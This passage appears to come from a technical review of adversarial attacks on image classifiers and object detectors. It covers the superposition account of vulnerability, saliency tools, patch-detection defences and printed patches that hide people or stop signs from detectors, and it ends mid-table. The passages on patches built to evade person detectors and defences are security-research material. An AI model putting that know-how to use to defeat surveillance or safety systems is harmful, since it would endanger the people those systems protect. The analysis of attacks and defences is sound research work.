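Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of bits, using another version of SimpleBits in which a second network simplifies the training pictures while the classifier learns from them. Accuracy fell as the number of bits fell, more steeply for CIFAR-10 photographs than for simpler datasets. At a given number of bits, SimpleBits preserved more accuracy than blurring, JPEG compression or a network that simplified pictures while matching their pixels. Its advantage over the pixel-matching network supports the earlier suggestion that matching pixels, as the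 Fraunhofer group's methods do, may be the wrong goal.

The trade-off was much milder when the researchers replaced a whole training set with a few synthetic pictures per class. When one classifier learned three sets of digits in turn, synthetic pictures with about a ninth of the bits preserved its accuracy. An explanation of a failure has to describe what a trained classifier responds to. Both results describe what a classifier needs to learn a task, so neither is a retained effect in the sense used here.

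Another test shows how far a sufficient picture can depart from the original. A classifier was trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with horizontal stripes from those overlaid with vertical stripes. SimpleBits removed everything except the tips of the vertical stripes. The tips are enough for the task, since a picture without them must have horizontal stripes, but they summarize the striped photograph poorly.

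The paper contains no adversarial inputs. Its closest test applies the method to unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs that a trained classifier got wrong. The simplified pictures suggested causes for the errors, such as a treetop, a circle or a colour, and the researchers edited the real photographs to remove them. The classifier gave the right label after each edit. Checking a proposed cause on the original picture is good practice that most saliency studies skip. But the paper shows only six chosen examples and reports no success rate or comparison with arbitrary edits of the same size.

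Adversarial noise could make the method fail in a way that ordinary mistakes do not. Fine noise takes many bits to encode, so the λ term would favor removing it, while L_pred would favor keeping whatever produces the wrong label. The search might isolate the part of the noise that causes the wrong label, or it might replace the noise with a simple picture of the wrong class. L_grad makes replacement less likely but does not rule it out. Simplifying genuine photographs of the wrong class would help distinguish the two outcomes, since a replacement should look much like the simplified photographs.

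### Useful features or interference

There are two main ways to interpret a pattern that survives simplification. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued for one, that datasets contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice. In their account, a classifier learns these patterns because they are useful, and an adversarial perturbation adds the ones that belong to the wrong class. To support this, they trained a classifier on adversarial images labelled with the wrong class, and it still classified clean images correctly.

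Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose instead that perturbations exploit the way networks store features. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than n by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The price is interference, because activating one feature also activates its neighbours a little. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and strength aᵢ, the layer's reading for feature j is

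aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

On ordinary images, few features are active, so their overlaps with the target feature add little to its reading. An attacker can add much more by slightly raising many features at once. If fifty unrelated features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target's reading. The perturbation would look like noise because the fifty features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. On this account, it would be a mistake to look for a meaning in each part of the pattern.

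Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to small perturbations generally rose with the number of stored features per dimension, except for a dip where features form opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features. The resulting networks were often more robust than expected from that reduction alone, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

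Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so the researchers measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, and they expected it to be less accurate when there is more superposition. It was more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than on the ordinary one, and they could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. However, adversarial training might instead confine a layer's activity to fewer effective dimensions, which would make it easier to rebuild without reducing the overlap between features.

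The paper also reports how many autoencoder features became active. In the last block of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. The paper reports no comparison with random noise of equal strength, and an autoencoder may activate extra features for any input unlike its training data.

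Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied superposition directly by narrowing a layer. In their toy networks, the attacks they found matched the theoretical optimum with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This match is weaker support than it appears, because those networks are linear and any gradient method would move in that direction with or without superposition. More tellingly, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs when each class had its own dimension. Attacks also transferred between networks 98 per cent of the time when the training data forced the features into the same arrangement, but only 5 per cent when the arrangement was free to vary.

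They then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack that turns a truck into a car would affect the scores for horse, ship and the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of the higher correlation follows from geometry, because two dimensions leave an attack few directions in which to move. In models without a narrow layer, the correlation rose when stronger regularisation reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial inputs to exist, but not that it is necessary.

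The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is consistent with both accounts. Gorton and Lewis explain it by proposing that adversarial images contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a network can still learn from them. The useful-features account would be better supported if a classifier with little overlap between its features stayed just as vulnerable, and if the pattern in the perturbation also predicted the wrong class in natural photographs. The interference account would be better supported if reducing the overlap in a full-sized classifier, without changing its accuracy or training data, removed most of the vulnerability. It would have further support if the measured overlaps predicted which unrelated features an attack activates. The results for vision transformers come closest to this last test, and they suggest that interference between classes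 in the output layer dominates only when that layer has little room for the classes. Overlap in earlier layers remains largely unmeasured.

Each account may hold for different perturbations. The recognisable shapes found by Akhtar and colleagues fit the view that attacks add features of the wrong class, although people notice these features, unlike the ones Ilyas and colleagues described. The 6.7 per cent survival rate of trimmed Carlini–Wagner perturbations fits an attack that adds up many small effects. It does not prove interference, because many faint but useful features would add up in the same way.

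### Requirements for explaining a missed detection

Promotion and suppression require both a true label and a wrong one. When a patch hides a person, there may be no wrong label to promote. In Faster R-CNN, the patch can shift probability to "background", but in a YOLO detector it can lower the objectness score without raising any other score. A replacement for the ratio would need to track the candidate boxes around the person, including discarded ones, and record whether clearing a region restores a box's score or position, or keeps the box from being removed as a duplicate.

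The group penalty also needs a different zero point for patches. With a faint perturbation, zero means the unaltered photograph, so using the same zero for a patch would reward uncovering the person. Measuring each group's difference from a grey or other control patch would avoid this and favour patches that are plain except in a few places. Analysts would have to report the retained effect both after deleting groups from the original patch and after optimising the remaining groups again, since the classifier results differ so much between the two.

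If SimpleBits were applied unchanged to a missed detection, it would return a black picture, just as the search for a minimal sufficient set would return an empty set. It would have to keep the photograph fixed and simplify only the patch, with L_pred comparing the detector's candidate boxes near the person instead of its final list. It would also need a generative model suited to patches, because Schirrmeister and colleagues used Glow, which was trained on very small photographs. Even then, researchers could attribute the miss to the simplified pattern only if a control patch with the same number of bits left the person detectable.

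## Tracing an adversarial image inside the detector

An analyst can find out where a detector loses an object by examining the values it computes between the image and the final list of boxes. Faster R-CNN suits this approach because it works in separate stages, and software can draw each stage's output as a picture. *DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive web tool that shows these pictures side by side for a clean photograph and its adversarial version.

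### Three stages of Faster R-CNN

The user picks a photograph from COCO. Next to it, the tool displays a version that the researchers altered with projected gradient descent, a standard method that builds up a perturbation in small steps. The user then chooses which of the detector's three modules to inspect:

| Module | What it computes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature pyramid | Feature maps at five scales, P2 to P6, where the later levels respond to larger objects | Pairs of maps, brighter where the features are stronger |
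| Region proposal network | Up to 1,000 boxes that may hold an object | Objectness maps, which show where an object is likely, and anchor-delta maps, which show how the network adjusts its preset boxes |
| Region-of-interest head | A label and a score for each proposed box, of which it keeps at most 100 | The final boxes and labels |

Another panel shows saliency maps for the overall result, which the tool computes from plain gradients or with Grad-CAM.

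In one of three worked examples, the detector finds a kite in the clean photograph but reports many nonexistent objects in the sky of the altered one. The finest pyramid level, P2, is bright only at the kite for the clean photograph but has bright spots across the sky for the altered one, and the objectness map shows the same scatter. The highlighted area in the Grad-CAM map also moves from the kite to the sky. The error is visible from the first module onwards.

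In another photograph, the detector still recognises a train but draws its box in the wrong place. The P2 maps barely differ between the clean and altered images. A clear difference appears only at the coarsest level, P6, where the anchor-delta map has horizontal bright areas for the clean image and tilted ones for the altered image. The researchers infer that the attack moved the box by affecting parts of the region proposal network.

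In the remaining example, the detector labels a bear as a dog, but the box is unchanged. The objectness maps for the original and altered images are almost identical at P6 because both show a large object in the centre. At P2, the area around the bear's nose is less active in the altered version.

### Differences between maps and their causes

None of the examples shows a missed object, although the paper opens with the danger of undetected pedestrians. The same maps could help locate the cause of such a failure. If the features around a person weaken in the feature pyramid, the failure starts there. If they stay strong but the objectness map goes dark around the person, the region proposal network has stopped proposing a box. If it still proposes one, the last module must have given the box a low score, labelled it "background" or removed it as a duplicate. The tool shows only that module's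 final output, so the user would need the discarded boxes and their scores to tell which of these happened.

A visible difference between two maps does not prove that the difference caused the error. Any change to an image, including harmless noise, alters the features somewhat, and the later modules inherit the alteration. One way to separate the two is to measure the relative change at each level ℓ:

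D_ℓ = ‖F_ℓ(x\*) − F_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖F_ℓ(x)‖

F_ℓ(x) is the feature map for the clean image, F_ℓ(x\*) is the feature map for the adversarial image, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose D at P2 is 0.30 for the adversarial image and 0.28 for the same photograph with random noise of equal strength. Almost any noise of that strength would then change P2 by about as much. If the values at P6 were 0.40 and 0.05, P6 would be a better place to look for the cause. *DetectorDetective* does not include this comparison with random noise.

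Even a difference far above the control shows only a correlation. To test for a cause, an analyst could run the detector on the adversarial image, replace the features at one level with those from the clean image, and check whether the correct box returns. If replacing P6 alone moved the train's box back, the altered features at P6 would be necessary for the error. The tool does not support this test either.

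People can also read the same saliency map in different ways. In the bear example, Vellaichamy and colleagues first write that the maps for both versions of the image emphasise the lower half of the face, and that the map for the altered version gives less emphasis to the eyes. A few sentences later, they write that the map gives less emphasis to the lower half of the face. The paper reports no user test to support their claim that the tool helps people understand attacks. Such a test could ask participants which change to the image would restore the correct detection, then compare the answers of those who saw the internal maps with those of participants who saw only the final boxes.

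### Choosing an output to differentiate

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly each pixel p affects one chosen number s that the model computes:

M(p) = |∂s / ∂x_p|

For a classifier, s is usually the score of the label. A detector has far more outputs to choose from. YOLOv5, for example, computes 25,200 candidate boxes per image. To explain a false detection, such as an object in the sky around the kite, the analyst can use the score of the reported box. To explain why a box has moved, as with the train, the analyst does better to use one of the box's coordinates than its score.

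When the box has vanished, the analyst has to go back to the candidates that the detector discarded. The filters make yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient, so the analyst needs a score computed before filtering. In a YOLO detector, the objectness score of a candidate that overlaps the missed person is a natural score to trace. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network may have dropped every box around the person. The last module then never computed a score for those boxes, and the analyst has to use the region proposal network's objectness map.

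A successful attack can also weaken the gradient the analyst needs. Detectors commonly convert a raw value z into a score s between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function whose slope is s(1 − s). This slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a score of 0.001. A patch that pushes a score close to zero therefore makes the saliency map for that score very faint. Computing the map from z instead of s avoids this problem.

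Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, avoids choosing a single candidate. The method works on video from a car and compares the detector's outputs for the current frame with those from half a second earlier. It then differentiates the average squared difference, J:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ)²

∂J/∂x = (2/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) · ∂fᵢ/∂x

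Here fᵢ(x) is one of the n outputs for the current frame, and rᵢ is the same output for the earlier frame. The second line shows why this works for vanished objects. If a car's objectness score fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the difference of −0.8 gives a large weight to the pixels that affect that score. An output that stayed at 0.7 has a weight of zero. The map therefore highlights pixels that affect the outputs that changed, and nobody has to specify which object is missing. In experiments with still images, the clean photograph could replace the earlier frame.

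Ordinary movement also changes the outputs. In Mu's tests, J averaged 46.9 when one of the two frames contained a patch and 25.5 when neither did, so more than half of the typical difference could arise without an attack. An average of 25.5 also means that the outputs being compared can't all lie between 0 and 1. They probably include box coordinates in pixels, so pixels that only shift a box may stand out too. Mu computes the map with guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients at certain steps backward through the network. This produces cleaner pictures, but they no longer show the exact gradient of J.

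### Influence that moves to another object

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses saliency maps to study a patch whose effect depends on its surroundings. With the patch on a stop sign, the detector still finds the sign until someone places a traffic cone nearby. The sign is the brightest part of the saliency map without the cone, but when the cone is added, the cone becomes the brightest part and the sign almost disappears. In a third picture, the attack failed and the detector found the sign despite the cone. Both objects were bright in that map, though the sign was dimmer than in the picture without the cone.

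The researchers write that these results "confirm" that the patch works by shifting the model's attention from the sign to the cone. The map for the failed attack makes this more plausible, because it lies between the other two, as their explanation predicts. But three maps are little evidence for a general mechanism. The meaning of a map also depends on which output it explains. If it explains only the boxes that the detector still reports, the sign will fade from the map because the detector missed it, so the fading can't explain the miss.

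The change in the scene is stronger evidence than the maps. Placing the cone makes the sign disappear from the output, so the cone must contribute to the failure. Showing that the cone has this effect only in combination with the patch would also require pictures of the cone beside an ordinary sign. The effect fits the finding by Navaratnarajah and colleagues that pixels outside an object's box can support its detection.

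### Lower confidence and suppressed features

In *AdvSerial*, Huang and colleagues tested adversarial clothing that lowered a YOLOv5 detector's average confidence in a person from 84.30 to 39.38 per cent and left 392 of 525 images below the detection threshold of 0.5. Most clean images scored above 0.8, while the adversarial ones scored mainly between 0 and 0.6. Many of the 133 people the detector still found must therefore have scored just above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would have made the attack look almost completely successful, while lowering it would have recovered some of the missed people.

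These figures show that the texture lowers the detector's confidence. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that it suppresses the features the detector uses to recognise a person. Their evidence includes the t-SNE plot discussed above and Grad-CAM maps for six people. The maps concentrate on the patch with an earlier adversarial pattern, AdvReal, but spread out and lose the outline of the body with the new texture. In several of the six cases, the detector labelled the person as something else, which suggests that the texture sometimes adds evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for a person.

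The average magnitude of the features inside YOLOv2, an older detector, was 3.21 with the new texture and between 3.42 and 3.63 with three other adversarial patterns. Huang and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of suppression, but they give no value for clean images, so the new texture's features may be no weaker than those an ordinary person produces.

Magnitude may also be the wrong measure, because an attack can lower the person score without making the features smaller overall. A simple detector could compute its person score as w · F, where F lists the features and w lists how much each counts towards "person". If w = (1, 0) and an attack changes F from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the score drops from 3 to 0 while the magnitude stays at 3. To support the claim of suppression, the researchers would have to measure the part of the features that counts towards the person score, for clean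 people, people in adversarial clothing and people in a control pattern.

A separate test of whether the attack works did include controls. Plain white, plain grey and random patterns made YOLOv2 miss between 13 and 17 per cent of people, compared with 90 per cent for the optimised texture. The optimised texture clearly caused most of the misses, but this result is compatible with either explanation of what happens inside the detector.

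### Locating a patch and covering it

Several defences use internal maps to find a patch. If the detector finds the missing object again after a defence covers the marked region, this is causal evidence that something in that region was hiding the object. A saliency map alone cannot provide such evidence.

If J exceeds a threshold, Mu's defence adds up the saliency in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, paints a neutral colour over the squares with unusually high totals, and runs the detector again. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) looks for unusual clusters of activity in a model's first layer and raises an alarm if it finds them, but does not cover anything. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) blurs the regions that contribute most to an image classifier's answer.

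| Defence | Model and data | Results with patches | Results on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu | Detector: YOLOv5s, driving video from BDD100K | Flags 95% of frames with large patches and 52% with small ones; mAP@.5 rises from 0.22 to 0.36 | Flags about 19% of frames; mAP@.5 falls from 0.46 to 0.44 |
| Byrd Victorica and colleagues | Detector: YOLOv2, INRIA Person and Pascal VOC | With one patch per object, 90% and 86% of decisions correct, clean images included | False alarms appear only as plotted curves |
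| Byrd Victorica and colleagues | Classifier: ResNet-50, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | With one patch per image, 97% and 99% of decisions correct, clean images included | False alarms appear only as plotted curves |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Classifier: ResNet-50, Imagenette | Accuracy rises from 0 to between 94% and 96% | Accuracy falls from 99.8% to 97.9%; no alarm, since it blurs every image |

The figures for Byrd Victorica and colleagues cover only patches that succeeded in changing the model's output.

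#### Covering regions in driving video

Mu tested the defence on 100 clean driving videos and on copies with a digital patch moving across the picture. Mu does not report a false-alarm rate, but the 19 per cent in the table follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall, and the figures for large and small patches give almost the same result. The published speeds suggest a lower rate. Clean video ran at 63 frames per second without the defence and 56 with it, but would have run at about 45 if the program had sent a fifth of the clean frames through the slow second step.

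False alarms do little harm here. On clean video, the program often finds no suspicious squares to cover, and mAP falls by only 0.02. The patch lowers mAP by 0.24, and covering the marked squares recovers 0.14 of that, or 58 per cent. This is good evidence that the map often marks the patch, though a comparison with covering random squares would have been useful. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because the patch also hides whatever is behind it.

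The program could miss a patch that comes into view slowly. When it raises no alarm, it stores the detector's output as a clean reference for later frames. It misses almost half of the small patches, so it can store outputs that a distant patch has already affected. As the patch gets closer and appears larger, the new outputs may differ too little from the stored ones to raise an alarm. Mu did not report results for this case separately.

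#### Recognising a patch from the first layer

Byrd Victorica and colleagues base SpaNN on the observation that a patch tends to produce a dense area of strong responses in the model's first layer. The program adds the layer's channels into one map and marks every position whose value exceeds a given fraction of the maximum. It repeats this for 20 fractions from 0 to 0.95, because an attacker who knew a single threshold could design a patch around it. Each time, it groups neighbouring marked positions into clusters and records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters and two measures of how spread out the clusters are. A small neural network then uses these 80 numbers to predict whether the image contains a patch.

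In the detector tests, SpaNN had been trained on one patch design and had to recognise another that looked more like a natural picture. On the INRIA images with one successful patch per person and their clean counterparts, it was correct 90.2 per cent of the time, against 87.9 per cent for Themis, the best competing method. All the published percentages for this comparison fit a set of 132 images, half of them clean, so the lead is probably three images. SpaNN had a clearer lead on the larger Pascal VOC collection, at 86.1 against 80.5 per cent. In the classifier tests on ImageNet, Themis was slightly better with a single patch, at 97.7 against 96.7 per cent, but far worse with two or four.

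SpaNN was about as accurate for patches that failed to hide anyone, with 92 per cent correct on INRIA. A security system could therefore use it to raise an alarm before an attack succeeds. It also means that the program responds to a patch's appearance rather than its effect on the detector, so the clusters reveal little about why a detector misses a person.

The researchers also optimised new patches both to hide people and to escape SpaNN. As they gave more weight to escaping, the patches' success at hiding people fell faster than SpaNN's success at detecting the patches. A version of SpaNN trained only on clean images and random numbers, with no patches, was correct for 88 per cent of INRIA images but only 72 per cent of Pascal VOC images.

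#### Blurring influential concepts in a classifier

Mehrotra and colleagues use CRAFT, a method that breaks a classifier's internal activity down into recurring patterns called concepts. In simplified form, it approximates a table of activations A as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

A ≈ U × W

Each row of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present at each position in an image. CRAFT then ranks the concepts by how much the classifier's output varies with them. The defence takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5 per cent of pixels where each is strongest. A patch that forces a wrong label should strongly activate that label's concepts.

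This recovered the correct label for 94 to 96 per cent of successfully attacked images, with patches that covered 1 to 3 per cent of the image. PatchCleanser, a defence that needs to know the patch size, recovered 90 to 92 per cent when run with fewer masks than usual. The new defence's results depend heavily on how much it blurs. When it blurred only the strongest 2 per cent of pixels for each concept, it recovered 62 per cent of images with the smallest patches and 52 per cent with the largest.

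The results for 1 and 2 per cent are almost identical, as are those for 3 and 4 per cent, and so on up to 10. This pattern would arise if the concept maps were 7 by 7 grids, with each cell covering about 2 per cent of the picture. A small patch that straddles two cells could then survive the blurring of one. At the recommended setting, the defence would blur three cells per concept and up to six in total, or about 12 per cent of the picture, which is several times the area of the patch. The defence's success shows that the patch usually lies in the blurred area, but a control that blurred six random cells would be needed to show how much the concepts contribute.

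The method would need another change to handle missed objects, because the defence starts from the concepts of the predicted class, and a detector that misses a person predicts no class for them. An analyst could use the concepts for "background" in Faster R-CNN, but those concepts might cover too many different scenes to single out a patch.

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

All of these maps could mislead an analyst if an attacker can control them. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) found in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that barely noticeable changes to an image can make its explanation map resemble a completely different one while hardly changing the model's output. They studied five explanation methods, including plain gradients, which *DetectorDetective* displays, and guided backpropagation, which Mu uses. They tested only image classifiers, so the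 result may not hold for object detectors. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design a patch to manipulate their concept maps, but have not tested their defence against such a patch.

Covering the marked region offers some protection against a false map. If the map points to a harmless part of the picture, covering that part will usually leave the object missing, and the analyst will know that something is wrong. A missing object does not prove that the map is false, though, because the object can also stay missing when the map is right but another part of the patch is enough to hide it. Mu's defence would still detect that objects had vanished if the map were manipulated, because its alarm depends on the detector's outputs and not on the map. But it would cover the wrong part of the frame.

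## Printed patches, camera images and compression

Most of the patterns described so far reached the model as image files, with every pixel unchanged after optimisation. Patterns used in the physical world are printed, photographed and usually compressed before they reach the model, and these steps simplify them by removing detail. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested how well patterns survive this process, using 630 photographs of people with and without printed posters.

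### From the file to the detector's input

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) is an early study of printed patches that hide people. Because a printer can reproduce only some colours, Thys and colleagues penalised each pixel by its distance from the nearest printable colour. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. During optimisation they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, resized it, added noise and changed its brightness and contrast at random, to imitate the effects of lighting and a moving camera on a print.

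A camera records less of a patch's detail as the patch gets farther away. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills 200 pixels of the picture's height, each pixel covers 8.5 millimetres. A 40-centimetre patch, the size Thys and colleagues used, then spans about 47 pixels, and stripes a few millimetres wide blend into their average colour. Seen from 45 degrees to the side, the patch is about 33 pixels wide.

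A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes its steps as proprietary and unknown to the user. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) presents attacks that target individual camera types by exploiting slight differences in this processing. The effect of a pattern can therefore depend on the camera as well as the model.

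Most detectors then resize the picture, which averages neighbouring pixels. At half size, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes uniform grey, while one with squares eight pixels wide keeps its pattern. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to avoid this loss by building patches from flat areas of colour. Against YOLOv2, patches with fewer than about 1,000 areas had little effect, and adding areas beyond that did not help.

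They also converted a finished patch into areas of flat colour without optimising it again. YOLOv2's average precision was 30.6 per cent with this version, 25.0 per cent with the patch by Thys and colleagues, and 92.2 per cent with random noise. If the finished patch was the one by Thys and colleagues, the flat version kept 92 per cent of the original's reduction in average precision relative to noise, so the gradations of colour within each area contributed little.

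### What JPEG removes

JPEG compression has five steps, and most of the loss occurs in two of them:

| Step | What the program does | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|
| Colour conversion | Separates brightness from two colour channels | Almost none |
| Colour subsampling (optional) | Averages the colour channels over small groups of pixels | Fine colour detail of equal brightness |
| Frequency transform | Describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine | Almost none |
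| Quantisation | Divides the strength of each wave by a set step and rounds the result | Faint waves, especially fine ones |
| Final coding | Packs the rounded numbers into fewer bits | None |

Quantisation uses larger steps for fine waves, to which people are less sensitive. Suppose a coarse wave and a fine wave both have a strength of 30, and their steps are 14 and 99. The coarse wave becomes 30/14 = 2.1, which rounds to 2 and decodes as 28. The fine wave becomes 30/99 = 0.3, which rounds to 0, so it disappears. A fine wave with a strength of 300 would survive, since 300/99 rounds to 3. JPEG therefore removes faint fine detail but can preserve a high-contrast texture. SimpleBits also shortens a picture's encoding, but it checks the model's answer as it does so, whereas JPEG rounds the same way for every model.

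The JPEG quality setting scales the quantization steps. In the most widely used software, quality 25 doubles the steps used at quality 50, and quality 90 reduces them to a fifth. Quality 90 is therefore a very mild test of whether an adversarial pattern survives compression.

### Digital patches and their controls

Thys and colleagues pasted their patches onto photographs and found that YOLOv2 detected 26 per cent of people with the best patch and 87 per cent with a patch of random noise. They also filmed a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but they did not measure how often it worked.

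Wu and colleagues extended the digital test to several detectors and added more informative controls. They optimised each patch on 10,000 COCO photographs of people to lower the objectness scores of all candidate boxes. One control was a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks similar to their YOLOv2 patch and contains people and umbrellas. The table gives the average precision for people, in per cent. The Faster R-CNN column is for a version that uses feature maps at several scales.

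| Patch on each person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Random noise | 52.0 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Made for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Made for this Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

Relative to grey, the painting has (48.0 − 43.4) / (48.0 − 10.7), or 12 per cent, of the YOLOv2 patch's effect on YOLOv2. On YOLOv3 it has 6 per cent, and on Faster R-CNN it does slightly less damage than grey. Similar content and colours are therefore not enough to reproduce the patch's effect. Colour alone does not explain the effect either, because the single colour Wu and colleagues selected as most damaging to YOLOv2 gave 48.5 per cent, which is no more damaging than grey.

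Covering the person causes much of the performance loss in some detectors. Faster R-CNN lost 32 points with grey patches and a further 28.5 with the YOLOv2 patch.

On the Pascal VOC photographs, a patch optimised on buses also lowered average precision for people, to 16.0 per cent, compared with 35.8 for a grey patch and 5.5 for a patch optimised on people. The patches seem to suppress the general evidence that an object is present, as expected from an optimisation that targets objectness.

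### Posters and the upside-down patch

For the physical test, Wu and colleagues printed ten patterns as posters and photographed them at 15 places, from two distances and at two heights. They counted a success when the detector drew no box around the person, and a partial success when the box covered less than half of the person. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) puts their best success rates at roughly 70 per cent for YOLOv2, 40 per cent for YOLOv3 and 10 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

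The controls were a white poster, the Seurat painting and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. The upside-down patch has the same area, colours, contrast and amount of fine detail as the upright one, and goes through the same printer and camera. If any busy pattern of that kind could hide a person, it should have worked as well upside down as upright. The upside-down patch performed poorly, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the patch exploits specialised behaviour that the detector has learned.

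Other explanations are possible. Turning the patch over also moves whatever was at chest height to the waist. Thys and colleagues found that their printed patch had to be in the right position, so the harmful part might have worked upside down if it had stayed in place. The patch also contains shapes that resemble people and umbrellas, and a detector trained on upright photographs may recognise such shapes only one way up. The painting only partly tests this idea because its figures differ in size and arrangement.

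A left-right mirror image would be a useful extra control because it keeps the shapes upright and at the same height. The discussion of the poster results does not compare the upside-down patch with the white one, so the upside-down patch may still have some of the effect.

Other detectors also respond to the patch made for YOLOv2. In the digital tests, it did slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN than the patch made for that detector. The printed version also fooled FCOS, a detector of a different design that was not used in the optimisation. Detectors trained on similar photographs may learn similar features, which would explain this better than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the poster covered the middle of the body, on which FCOS relies. The control posters covered it too and failed to fool FCOS. The patches also reduced the scores of detectors trained on Pascal VOC instead of COCO,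 so the shared features do not depend on a single dataset.

Transfer was much weaker when the researchers counted successful evasions. At ten locations, they photographed shirts printed with the patches. The best shirts designed for YOLOv2 fooled it about half the time but rarely fooled other detectors. Detectors often split a person in such a shirt into several boxes, which lowers average precision even though they still detect the person. Claims of transfer based only on average precision can therefore overstate evasion.

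### Why printed patterns lose strength

Wu and colleagues found that all their patches worked less well as posters than as image files. To find out why, they made "paper dolls" by printing 20 COCO photographs, laying small printed patches over the people and photographing the result. The dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters did. Because the small prints were very accurate, the researchers attribute most of the loss to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

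The test is not enough to support that conclusion. They had also suggested that digital patches benefit from artificial edges created when software pastes them into the picture. Neither posters nor dolls have such edges, so this explanation also predicts that the two will perform alike. They could have distinguished between the two explanations by putting the digitally patched pictures through the same resizing and compression without printing anything.

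Lu and colleagues had already found a large gap between digital and printed patterns in 2017. They optimised three stop-sign patterns on frames from many videos so that the patterns would work from different distances, then printed them and filmed the signs from a car. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found each sign. The physical figures are totals from the frames with trees behind the sign, because the detector often missed even an ordinary sign against the sky.

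| Pattern | Digital version found | Printed version found | Ordinary sign found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | 1 of 110 | 58 of 81 | 80 of 81 |
| Large change, penalised for departing from a normal sign | 10 of 110 | 26 of 79 | 34 of 37 |
| Extreme change, with the same penalty and many more optimisation steps | 1 of 40 | 13 of 77 | 71 of 77 |

All three patterns worked almost equally well as image files, but the extreme one worked best in print. The ordinary sign was smaller than the printed ones, which should have made it harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect.

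Distance complicates such tests because a distant object covers fewer pixels and the pattern on it loses detail. The detector found the sign with the first pattern in all 20 frames at short range, but in only 12 of 34 at long range. Zheng and colleagues saw the opposite with patches on people, which lost much of their effect as the camera moved away.

Bagley and colleagues separated the effect of the patches from the effect of distance by attaching a screen to cardboard figures and testing them at two to nine metres. The screen showed a patch or one of two controls, a blank screen or random noise. The figures became harder to detect with distance even with the controls, while the patches' own effect tended to shrink, though erratically. A screen avoids the losses of printing, so these results reflect the camera and viewing conditions more than the printer.

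Lu and colleagues also halved the resolution of their images and enlarged them again. This undid the faint perturbations they had made for single photographs. Faster R-CNN had missed the sign in all ten altered photographs, and now found it in all ten. The resizing barely affected the digital patterns made for many views, and the detector still found at most 18 of 110 signs. Lu and colleagues suggest that faint perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, while bold ones work because the detector recognises a pattern. The printed signs also kept their effect, but this is weaker evidence because the camera had already removed most of the detail that halving the resolution could remove.

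### Area and repeated patterns

Niederhut argues that adversarial clothing has become more successful mainly because the patterns have grown. He optimised one patch to cover 30 per cent of a person's bounding box and another to cover 20 per cent, and printed each on shirts in two sizes. He then filmed one person in each shirt for about six seconds, from two metres away, and ran YOLOv2 on the frames.

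| Patch | Printed size | Frames with the person missed | Average confidence |
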